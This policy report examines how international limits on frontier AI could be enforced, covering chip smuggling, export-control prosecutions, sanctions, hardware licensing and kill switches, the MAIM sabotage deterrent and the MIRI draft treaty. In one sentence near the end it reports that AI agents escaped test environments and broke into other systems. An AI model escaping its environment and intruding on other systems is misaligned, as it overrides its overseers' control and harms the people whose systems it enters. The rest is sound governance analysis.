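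The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the US rule on remote access to AI chips, but a different agency has to enforce it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. The rule is less than three weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

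### How many chips did smugglers move?

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) forecast that buyers linked to China could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. The real number was probably higher. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

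CNAS simulated two smuggling routes, one for small lots bought from resellers and one for large orders placed by cloud companies acting as fronts. It based the number and size of the orders on press reports where it could, and ran the simulation many times with different values for each uncertain figure. As a separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers this figure unreliable.

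Epoch AI extended the estimate to the end of 2025 and cites another by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

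The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both later ones borrow from the CNAS model. Epoch AI did add something new by estimating the number in two ways. One calculation starts with chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The other starts with the number of sellers in China and how much each sells, and gives a median of about 700,000.

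Most of the uncertainty comes from undiscovered cases. Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of these really reached China, the detected total is 141,000. The true total would then be 564,000 if authorities and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median assumption. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, which would put the true total anywhere from 1.4 million down to 176,000.

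Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged chips. One involves people at the American server maker Super Micro. The other rests on press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Nobody has shown in court that these chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be a serious problem for a treaty. That is 29 times the size of the 10,000-chip site in the earlier examples. Many different buyers own the smuggled chips, so no single developer could use them all, but a few percent of them would match that site.

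Smuggling also seems to depend on how strict the rules are. While the United States blocked H20 sales from April to July 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips, according to a Financial Times report cited by Epoch AI. Black-market demand appeared to fall when the ban ended. Allowing more legal sales can therefore reduce smuggling, but the buyers still get chips.

### Prosecutions in the United States and Taiwan

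On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that a three-count indictment charges him with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five federal prosecutions. Most of what follows is alleged by prosecutors and has not been established in court.

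The largest American case is against three men connected with Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifically describes only $510 million worth arriving, in April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that the defendants deceived inspectors who came to check the equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) concludes from the case that inspectors must confirm who is showing them round and test whether the machines work, because a matching serial number is not enough.

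Some of the firmest evidence comes from a case involving far fewer chips. A plea deal in the case of Hao Global, an American company, covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

Taiwanese prosecutors brought their own case on 24 August 2026. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports charges against nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the number at eight. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the alleged scheme involved 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager its central figure. At eight chips per server, that is 1,040 chips, each considerably faster than an H100, and together they could exceed the limit in MIRI's draft within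 a month.

The alleged schemes are broadly similar. A company that looks legitimate buys the chips, intermediaries move them through a third country, and the paperwork hides the real customer. Solar companies also went through third countries, but mostly by building factories there, which takes longer and is often legal.

Investigators usually discover illegal chip exports late, and arrests do not recover the chips. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips by mobile network, notes that investigators had to reconstruct such shipments from business records months or years afterwards. Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people in August 2025 over exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022, which suggests a lag of nearly three years. In the earlier model of repeated cooperation, the agreement with the smaller prize could survive a lag only about half that long.

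Chip smuggling is profitable enough to attract replacements for those who get caught. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips sell for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Ignoring other costs, a smuggler who sells chips for twice the purchase price breaks even after losing half of all shipments, and one who sells them for 1.5 times the price breaks even after losing a third. Seizures alone would therefore have to be very frequent to end the trade. Prison sentences also deter smugglers, but mainly those whom American or allied police can reach.

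### How large is the enforcement agency?

The head of BIS told Congress in July that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) puts the enforcement unit's 2026 budget at $122 million, which pays for 299 positions. Only 25 of its officials work abroad. Nvidia reported in November that its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in one quarter, or the equivalent of the unit's annual budget about every two and a half hours.

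This comparison slightly overstates the mismatch, because more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from the largest cloud companies, whose purchases are relatively easy to follow. But BIS also has to police exports of many other goods, including those that Russia wants for its war in Ukraine. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 but had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

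The administration has asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget to $301 million in 2027, with 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. It wants $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as a whole, up from $235 million (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). Kessler thinks the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Avellar and Grunewald agree that even the requested increase would not be enough, and they would have BIS accredit private auditors to do part of the work, because the number of auditors could grow with the trade.

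Penalties have risen faster than staff. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. The biggest recent settlement Kessler mentions, $252 million, was with Applied Materials over chipmaking machines. Fines like that can influence a large company with a reputation to protect, but they matter less to a front company that its owners can close.

BIS also lacks information that more staff would not provide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on somebody being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, whether it has moved on through a third country, and who is renting it, but provide no way to do so. Under current American law, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know, or deliberately avoid finding out, that it plans to divert the chips. The location checks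 in the proposed Chip Security Act, which passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026, would provide some of the missing information.

### Have the controls held China back?

One argument that the controls work is that China's share of the world's AI computing power is small even when smuggled chips are counted. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of those chips raises the share from just over 5% to nearly 9%, which is still low for the world's second-largest economy. Smuggled chips also cost more. A developer that pays double gets $500 million worth of hardware for $1 billion, and cannot turn to the manufacturer when it breaks. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a control can be useful even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

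The quality of Chinese models is less encouraging for supporters of the controls. In December 2026, the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the best public closed models. Chinese developers got some of their compute from legal chips such as the H800 and H20, and they could rent more abroad. Smuggled chips, efficient training methods and copying from American models probably also helped, but nobody has established how much each of these factors contributed.

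Supporters of the controls can reply that the quality of a country's best model is a poor measure of what the controls do. Compute also determines how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, and a shortage could reduce both first. That is plausible, but the number of customers hardly matters if the purpose is to stop a country from training a dangerous model.

Critics think the controls speed up China's efforts to replace American chips. In 2023 Rhodium Group's *All In* described the controls as a big bet that time and innovation would favour the United States even as China hurried to find substitutes. A month before those controls came out, Huawei had released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, which was more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. Chinese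 developers that cannot count on buying from Nvidia have a good reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, and each new customer helps Huawei pay for its next generation of chips.

China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted the imports, which suggests that it would have protected Huawei to some extent even without the controls. Chinese chips were also a poor substitute for years. Of the 22 notable models developed in China by early 2025 whose training hardware was known, CNAS found that only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

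The ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, but the ban on advanced chip-making machines limits how many Huawei can get made. Allowing more chip sales while keeping the ban on machines would therefore slow the switch to Huawei's chips, though it would also give Chinese developers more compute in the meantime.

Even the controls on manufacturing have had gaps. CNAS lists TSMC in Taiwan, along with SMIC, as a maker of Huawei's AI chips, and American officials were investigating TSMC's role in 2025. So some of the chips that appeared to be Chinese substitutes were made in Taiwan. Any treaty that relies on a few factories could face the same problem, because a manufacturer can know exactly how many chips it makes and still be wrong about who ordered them. The United States now requires manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips need a licence, and the November rule left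 them fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

The controls seem to have limited China's stock of compute much more than the quality of its best models. Their effect on Huawei is harder to judge because nobody knows how fast it would have grown without them.

### What would change if the buyer's government helped?

American law forbids sending controlled chips to China without a licence, but selling them inside China is legal. Journalists cited by Epoch AI found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, many advertising openly. If China had agreed to a limit, its police could close these businesses and ask them for their customers' names. Big data centres could no longer run unregistered chips without risking trouble with the Chinese authorities. Some smuggling would continue, as it does with drugs, but it is harder to hide a data centre from its own government than from a foreign one.

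Beijing's restrictions on the H20 show that it can influence what Chinese companies buy when it wants to, but not that it could stop a black market, since smugglers are much harder to control than large companies ordering openly from Nvidia.

Cooperation between governments would also let inspectors compare the exporting country's records with the importing country's. With a shared register, 1,000 chips leaving one country would have to appear as 1,000 arrivals in another. At present, BIS may know that 1,000 chips left for a customer in Southeast Asia, but not how many are still there. Avellar and Grunewald write that tracking chips after a foreign company buys them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it would require company records and perhaps inspections abroad.

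Avellar and Grunewald also propose random recalls. An inspector would pick chips by serial number, and the owner would have a day or two to send them to the nearest American embassy or consulate. If a customer has secretly passed on a tenth of its chips, 30 random requests have a 96% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. The owner would lose little working time, since data centres replace faulty chips anyway. But the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and host governments would have to tolerate an American agency recalling equipment from private companies in their countries.

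The governments of transit countries can help enforce the controls even if China does not. Taiwan's indictment is one example. Singapore arrested three people in a case involving servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS. But Singapore and its neighbours earn money from data centres, and some of them may resent needing American permission to buy chips when American companies operating there do not need it.

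Help from the buyer's government is least reliable when that government is breaking the agreement. If its army wanted to acquire chips secretly, the police would not search the army's data centres, and customs officers could let the shipments through. Enforcement would then depend mostly on the exporting countries' records and any inspections the treaty allowed.

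## Who would punish a violation, and would the punishment work?

If a government broke a frontier AI agreement, other governments would have to punish it themselves, because there is no world police force to do it. Punishing it would do some harm to their own economies or security. Scholars disagree about how much these obstacles matter, because most countries seem to keep most of their treaties without anyone forcing them.

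### Do countries need to fear punishment?

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments seldom break treaties on purpose, because they choose which treaties to sign, bargain over the terms, and leave the implementation to officials who are used to following rules. When a government falls short, the usual reasons are that the wording is unclear, that it lacks the means to comply, or that the required changes take time. Clarification, technical help and openness would then be better remedies than punishment. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure compliance in general. It is hard to say, for example, how Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan should be weighed against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

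One of their cases shows how unclear wording can lead to a violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some up to 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably legal, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, which was a violation. Some observers thought the earlier lack of a US response had encouraged it. AI developers could test a compute threshold in the same way, by splitting one run into two and waiting to see whether anyone complained.

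Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that compliance looks good because most treaties require little. They compare governments to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. The SALT II agreement of 1979, for instance, let each superpower expand its stock of nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%, about as much as both had already planned.

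In one model, two countries with 100% tariffs agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other raises its tariffs again for a time. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. At an interest rate of 5% per period, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. The punishment must cost the cheater at least as much as it gained, but does not have to match the harm done.

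That standard would be hard to meet for AI. Under the invented figures at the start, a violator had about a one-in-three chance of being punished, so deterring a violation worth $100 billion to it would take a penalty of about $290 billion.

Downs and colleagues also point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which demanded a lot of its signatories. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000, while one Japanese and one Italian cruiser were each 20% bigger than announced. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as their agreements became more ambitious. Before 1995, members had authorised retaliation only once, and an accused country could block a ruling against it. The World Trade Organization's rules removed that veto.

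The two camps are mostly describing different treaties. An AI agreement would produce many honest disputes about how to count FLOP, which suit the methods that Chayes and Chayes recommend. But a ban on superintelligence would require governments to give up something they may consider decisive. Unless both sides preferred joint restraint, such a ban would be the kind of deep agreement that needs heavy punishment.

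### What 224 studies and a fleet of oil tankers suggest

In 2022 the health law scholar Steven Hoffman and his colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties work. They found 224 quantitative evaluations among 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters and the sea had no measurable effect overall.

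Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice linked to better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. These findings are evidence against AI proposals that offer little beyond inspections.

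The review is weaker evidence on arms control than it sounds. It covered only treaties with more than two members, so it left out the INF Treaty and New START. Some treaties in the sample may have worked without being well studied. Countries also choose which treaties get enforcement clauses, so the clauses may not be why those treaties succeeded. The review did find that treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to do better, which suits an agreement that starts with the United States and China.

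A study of oil pollution avoids some of these problems because it compares two rules for the same ships. Tankers used to wash their tanks with seawater after unloading and pump the oily mixture overboard. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that an average tanker lost about 400 tons of oil per voyage this way, or 0.4% of its cargo. One international rule limited the discharge to 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, which is less than seven tons for a ship of that size. Another required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water.

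Tanker owners had good reason to prefer the limit on oil discharges to the rule requiring separate ballast tanks. The tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the oil could save $17,000 a voyage. Yet Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* found much higher compliance with the tank rule. Inspectors in any port could check the tanks, and the port's government could detain the ship. Illegal discharges happened at sea, and only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute some of them. Separate tanks also directly prevented illegal discharges, because they left a ship with much less oily water to get rid of.

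For AI, this favours rules about hardware, such as requiring slow connections between groups of chips, over a limit on the total FLOP an owner may use. But foreign governments can detain a tanker when it visits their ports, and they have no such opportunity with a data centre, because it doesn't move. The best substitute is to enforce the rule at the factory, so any restriction would have to be in the chip before the buyer gets it.

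### Matching the breach, or stopping short of that

The simplest punishment is for the other members to stop complying too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement that relies on this threat. Members would fit their AI chips with devices that prove compliance, and each would know that if it cheated, the others would probably stop complying and stop proving their compliance.

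This threat is credible because a government that discovers a rival's secret project will want to restart its own, and doing so requires no vote or court ruling. But restarting brings back the race that the treaty was meant to prevent, and it does not help if the violator already has a decisive lead. It is also out of proportion to a small violation. Few governments would abandon a working treaty over a single run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cheat could expect to get away with several such runs.

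*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests smaller steps. The verification body could ask for an explanation, investigate, demand closer monitoring, order a temporary pause at a site, or impose partial penalties. A pause looks especially useful because it would stop the suspected run at once, at a cost most governments could accept while investigators work. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, shutting down 10,000 of them for 30 days would cost the owner about $14 million.

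The investigators would also have to find out who was responsible. A company might have rented the chips without telling the cloud provider what they were for, or a government might have arranged the violation. The same paper proposes requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations on their own territory. A government that reports and prosecutes one of its own companies gives other governments some reason to believe it was not involved.

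### How often do economic sanctions work?

The best-known count of sanctions, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, found that they succeeded in 40 of 115 cases from 1914 to 1990, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 and accepted only five as successes. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and that in eight the target had not made the demanded concession.

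Cato Unbound published a table of updated figures from the same research programme that separates cases by goal, including those that sought only a modest change of policy. Cato Institute (2019), which opposes most sanctions, cites a lower figure for sanctions that one country imposes alone.

| Cases counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All goals, 1914–1990, original count | 40 of 115 | 35% |
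| The same cases, Pape's recount | 5 of 115 | 4% |
| Modest policy change, 1914–1969 | 7 of 11 | 64% |
| Modest policy change, 1970–2014 | 16 of 35 | 46% |
| Sanctions by one country alone | not given | 13% |

Much of the gap comes from different definitions of success, and Sabatini and Isard (2025) still call for a proper way to measure success. These counts also leave out threats that worked without being carried out, such as the European Union's threat over American steel tariffs in 2003. A sanctions clause in a treaty might therefore deter more violations than the table suggests.

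Still, stopping an AI programme that a government believes is decisive is more than a modest change of policy. Sanctions also fail when the target can buy elsewhere. Econlib reports that Australia stopped selling uranium to France from 1983 to 1986 in protest at French nuclear tests in the Pacific, but the world price fell and France bought replacement uranium for less than it had been paying.

The United States and China can each hurt the other badly, which makes both cautious. When Washington raised tariffs in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the two sides agreed to a truce. If either government punished the other for an AI violation, it would have to expect similar retaliation.

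### Cutting off chips

Governments that control the chip supply could stop selling to a violator. Over several years this would be a severe penalty, because the violator's rivals would keep getting better chips. But it would not affect the chips the violator already has. By the estimate used earlier, China owns 1.12 million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled ones. A tenth of them could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than nine months. A cut-off would therefore be a much stronger deterrent to a government planning for the next decade than to one that thought it was a few months from a decisive system.

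*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests faster penalties, such as revoking a chip's licence or having the chip deactivate itself when it passes a FLOP limit. The licences would have to be short, because ten thousand H100s with one-month licences could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP before the licences expired. With weekly licences, they could still reach 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

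*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions a stronger version, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's chips, though the draft itself does not require them. Such switches would solve the problem of slow punishment, but each government would fear that the other might use them in a crisis unrelated to AI. The switches would also be an obvious target for hackers.

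### Shutting outsiders out of the club

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to attract members. Members had to stop buying the gases from non-members, and later to stop selling the gases to them. A country that stayed out would have had fewer and fewer partners for this trade. Rich members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

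Downs and colleagues are skeptical of the protocol, citing research suggesting that it mostly required cuts that producers were willing to make anyway. This criticism is fair for the protocol's first years, but governments later tightened it from a partial cut to a complete phase-out. Scott Barrett, an economist whose early work Downs and colleagues cite, came to see the trade restrictions as an important part of the protocol's success.

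The protocol has also survived a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 were rising, and measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. No other country had to impose sanctions. Chayes and Chayes could reasonably cite this case as support, since Beijing had signed in good faith and its problem was controlling its own companies. But the gas was cheap and replaceable, so Beijing lost little by stopping its production.

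An AI club could sell chips and cloud services only to countries that accepted inspections. The offer might attract many countries in the Global South, which, according to Chatham House, care more about access to AI infrastructure than about writing their own rules. A club could also stop companies from moving to whichever country has the weakest rules. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects the risk of such moves to push like-minded countries towards common rules, but expects their competing interests to divide them again.

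The club would be strongest if both the United States and China belonged to it, because outsiders would then have no other source of advanced chips. If either stayed outside, it could supply any country the club refused. MIRI estimates that without global enforcement, a pause by the two would last only a couple of years before another country caught up. Trade measures could extend the pause.

### Sabotage and military force

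In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a deterrent that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country tries to gain control through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has less reason to try. The rivals might begin by secretly disrupting training runs, then attack data centres and power stations with malware, and finally bomb the data centres.

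The three think great powers are already in this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear beforehand and to build data centres far from cities so that fewer people would die in an attack.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, while MAIM requires a country to strike first, based on a guess about its rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold made this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies could miss a breakthrough in algorithms or wrongly report one. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND also criticised MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), partly because attacks on a rival's data centres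 could start a wider war.

Supporters can answer that an uncertain threat can still deter, but it does so only if the expected loss outweighs the gain from a violation. If a government sees a 20% chance of losing a $50 billion data centre, its expected loss is $10 billion, which is little compared with a lasting military advantage. The government could also reduce the risk by spreading its chips over more sites or copying the weights elsewhere every few hours.

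The MIRI draft treaty allows sabotage and force after milder steps. A country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then order an inspection, and the country must give inspectors access within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes.

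Any member may take such action on its own if it has credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. It should try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, unless there is no time. It must announce its purpose and stop when the threat is over, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A country may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but must first give up its large groups of AI chips.

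These deadlines are very short for diplomacy but still leave enough time to exceed the computing limit. In the six days allowed for an explanation and access, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

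The promise not to retaliate is even harder to believe. The attacks that MIRI cites as precedents are the Stuxnet malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which could have devastated Seoul even before it had the bomb, was never attacked in this way. A nuclear power whose most valuable data centre had been destroyed would probably not feel bound by its promise not to retaliate.

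### What if the violator is the United States or China?

The United States and China are the countries most able to break a limit on frontier AI, and also the hardest to punish. Both are permanent members of the UN Security Council. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so either country could veto its own punishment. The 2015 Iran deal's snapback procedure prevented such vetoes, but Iran was not a permanent member and could not have blocked the procedure when the Council adopted it.

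Under the MIRI draft, a guilty member of the Executive Council could still block an inspection. The council's first members are the United States and China, and both must agree before a suspected site is inspected. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the monitoring data and letting each reach its own conclusion. In effect, each would police the other, and the council would matter mainly for violations by third countries.

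Other countries have some power over the United States and China. If all the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines stopped deliveries, even the United States would be harmed within months. But most of these countries rely on American protection, so they would be far more willing to act against China. That gives China one reason to distrust an agreement that depends on them.

Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically impossible for Washington and Beijing at present. Washington sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and Beijing cannot accept inspections that expose model weights. The institute expects serious rules only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. That seems likely, although a crisis could equally convince each side that it needs to get ahead of the other. Verification methods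 that would hide the weights from inspectors might weaken China's objection, if engineers can make them work.

If the United States and China can punish only each other, the most important penalty is the end of the agreement. That could be enough to deter violations only if both countries feared an uncontrolled race more than they wanted to win it.

### Koonin's case against regulating AI development

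Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official at the Hoover Institution, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that no global regime could control who builds capable AI. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders.

He says inspectors would have nothing distinctive to look for. Nuclear programmes need rare materials and large factories, but AI methods are public, the chips are on sale and anyone can copy a model's weights. From outside, a training run looks the same as weather forecasting. A determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account. Countries would also cheat, because AI brings military power as well as wealth. Climate agreements have fallen far short of their goals even though the incentive to cheat on them is mostly economic. He expects open societies to comply visibly while authoritarian ones do as they please.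 He also argues that a limit would deny people better medicine and higher productivity, and that no government could defend that for long.

Koonin's first argument holds for small models but has not so far held for frontier ones. Nobody can rent 100,000 H100s without a cloud company noticing, a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and the biggest data centres are visible from space. His own advice, that the United States should stay at the frontier and secure its supply chains, would make little sense if frontier models could be built in a bedroom. But his argument becomes more accurate as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

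Koonin starts from similar evidence about self-interest to Downs and colleagues, but he gives up on deep agreements, while they would look for stronger enforcement. He also says little about the stag hunt, in which self-interest favours keeping an agreement that both sides can check. He notes that Niall Ferguson, also at the Hoover Institution, draws on Cold War history to call for a US–China détente built on AI arms control.

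Koonin's argument about benefits applies mostly to future improvements, because the MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, including in medicine. Losing those improvements would be a real loss for voters, but a less visible one than Koonin implies, because they have not seen them yet. His argument gets stronger the longer a limit lasts, and MIRI wants one that could last for decades.

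Koonin would negotiate only narrow agreements, for example against AI that helps to design biological weapons or attacks the systems that control nuclear weapons. Governments might well find these easier to sign, but by his own standard of verification they are some of the most difficult cases. They would be harder to check than a ceiling on very large training runs, because they concern what somebody does with a model, often in a secret military programme.

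### National law would do most of the work

A treaty binds governments, but companies do most of the training, so each member would have to write the treaty's rules into national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make violations a crime. Under the MIRI draft, each country would likewise set up an agency that can penalise people for forbidden AI research. Courts and regulators could then deal with ordinary violations, and other governments would need to step in only when a state failed to act or broke the rules itself.

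The European Commission already has some of the powers needed to punish violations. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. A company might pay that for a model that gave it a decisive lead, but losing the European market would cost it far more.

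The Commission has not yet used these powers against a leading developer. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so does not cover such tests. A treaty on development would have to cover research, because otherwise a company could train a forbidden model and use it only internally.

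American states have gone less far. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The company in the example above earns that much in about ten minutes. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. None of these laws limits the size of a training run, but a treaty's inspectors could use the reports and audits as a starting point.

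The federal government has shown that it can act much faster than the WTO, whose case over American steel tariffs took more than 20 months to produce a result. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, without a new law from Congress, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

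But withdrawing a model is easier than stopping its development. Anthropic kept the weights, and the American government gave the order for its own reasons. Under a treaty, American officials might have to shut down an American project because Chinese inspectors had complained about it, and vice versa. National laws could make enforcement depend less on officials' goodwill by automatically suspending a site's licence during an inspection. Companies would then have to persuade a court to lift the suspension, although a legislature that no longer wanted the treaty could still repeal the law.
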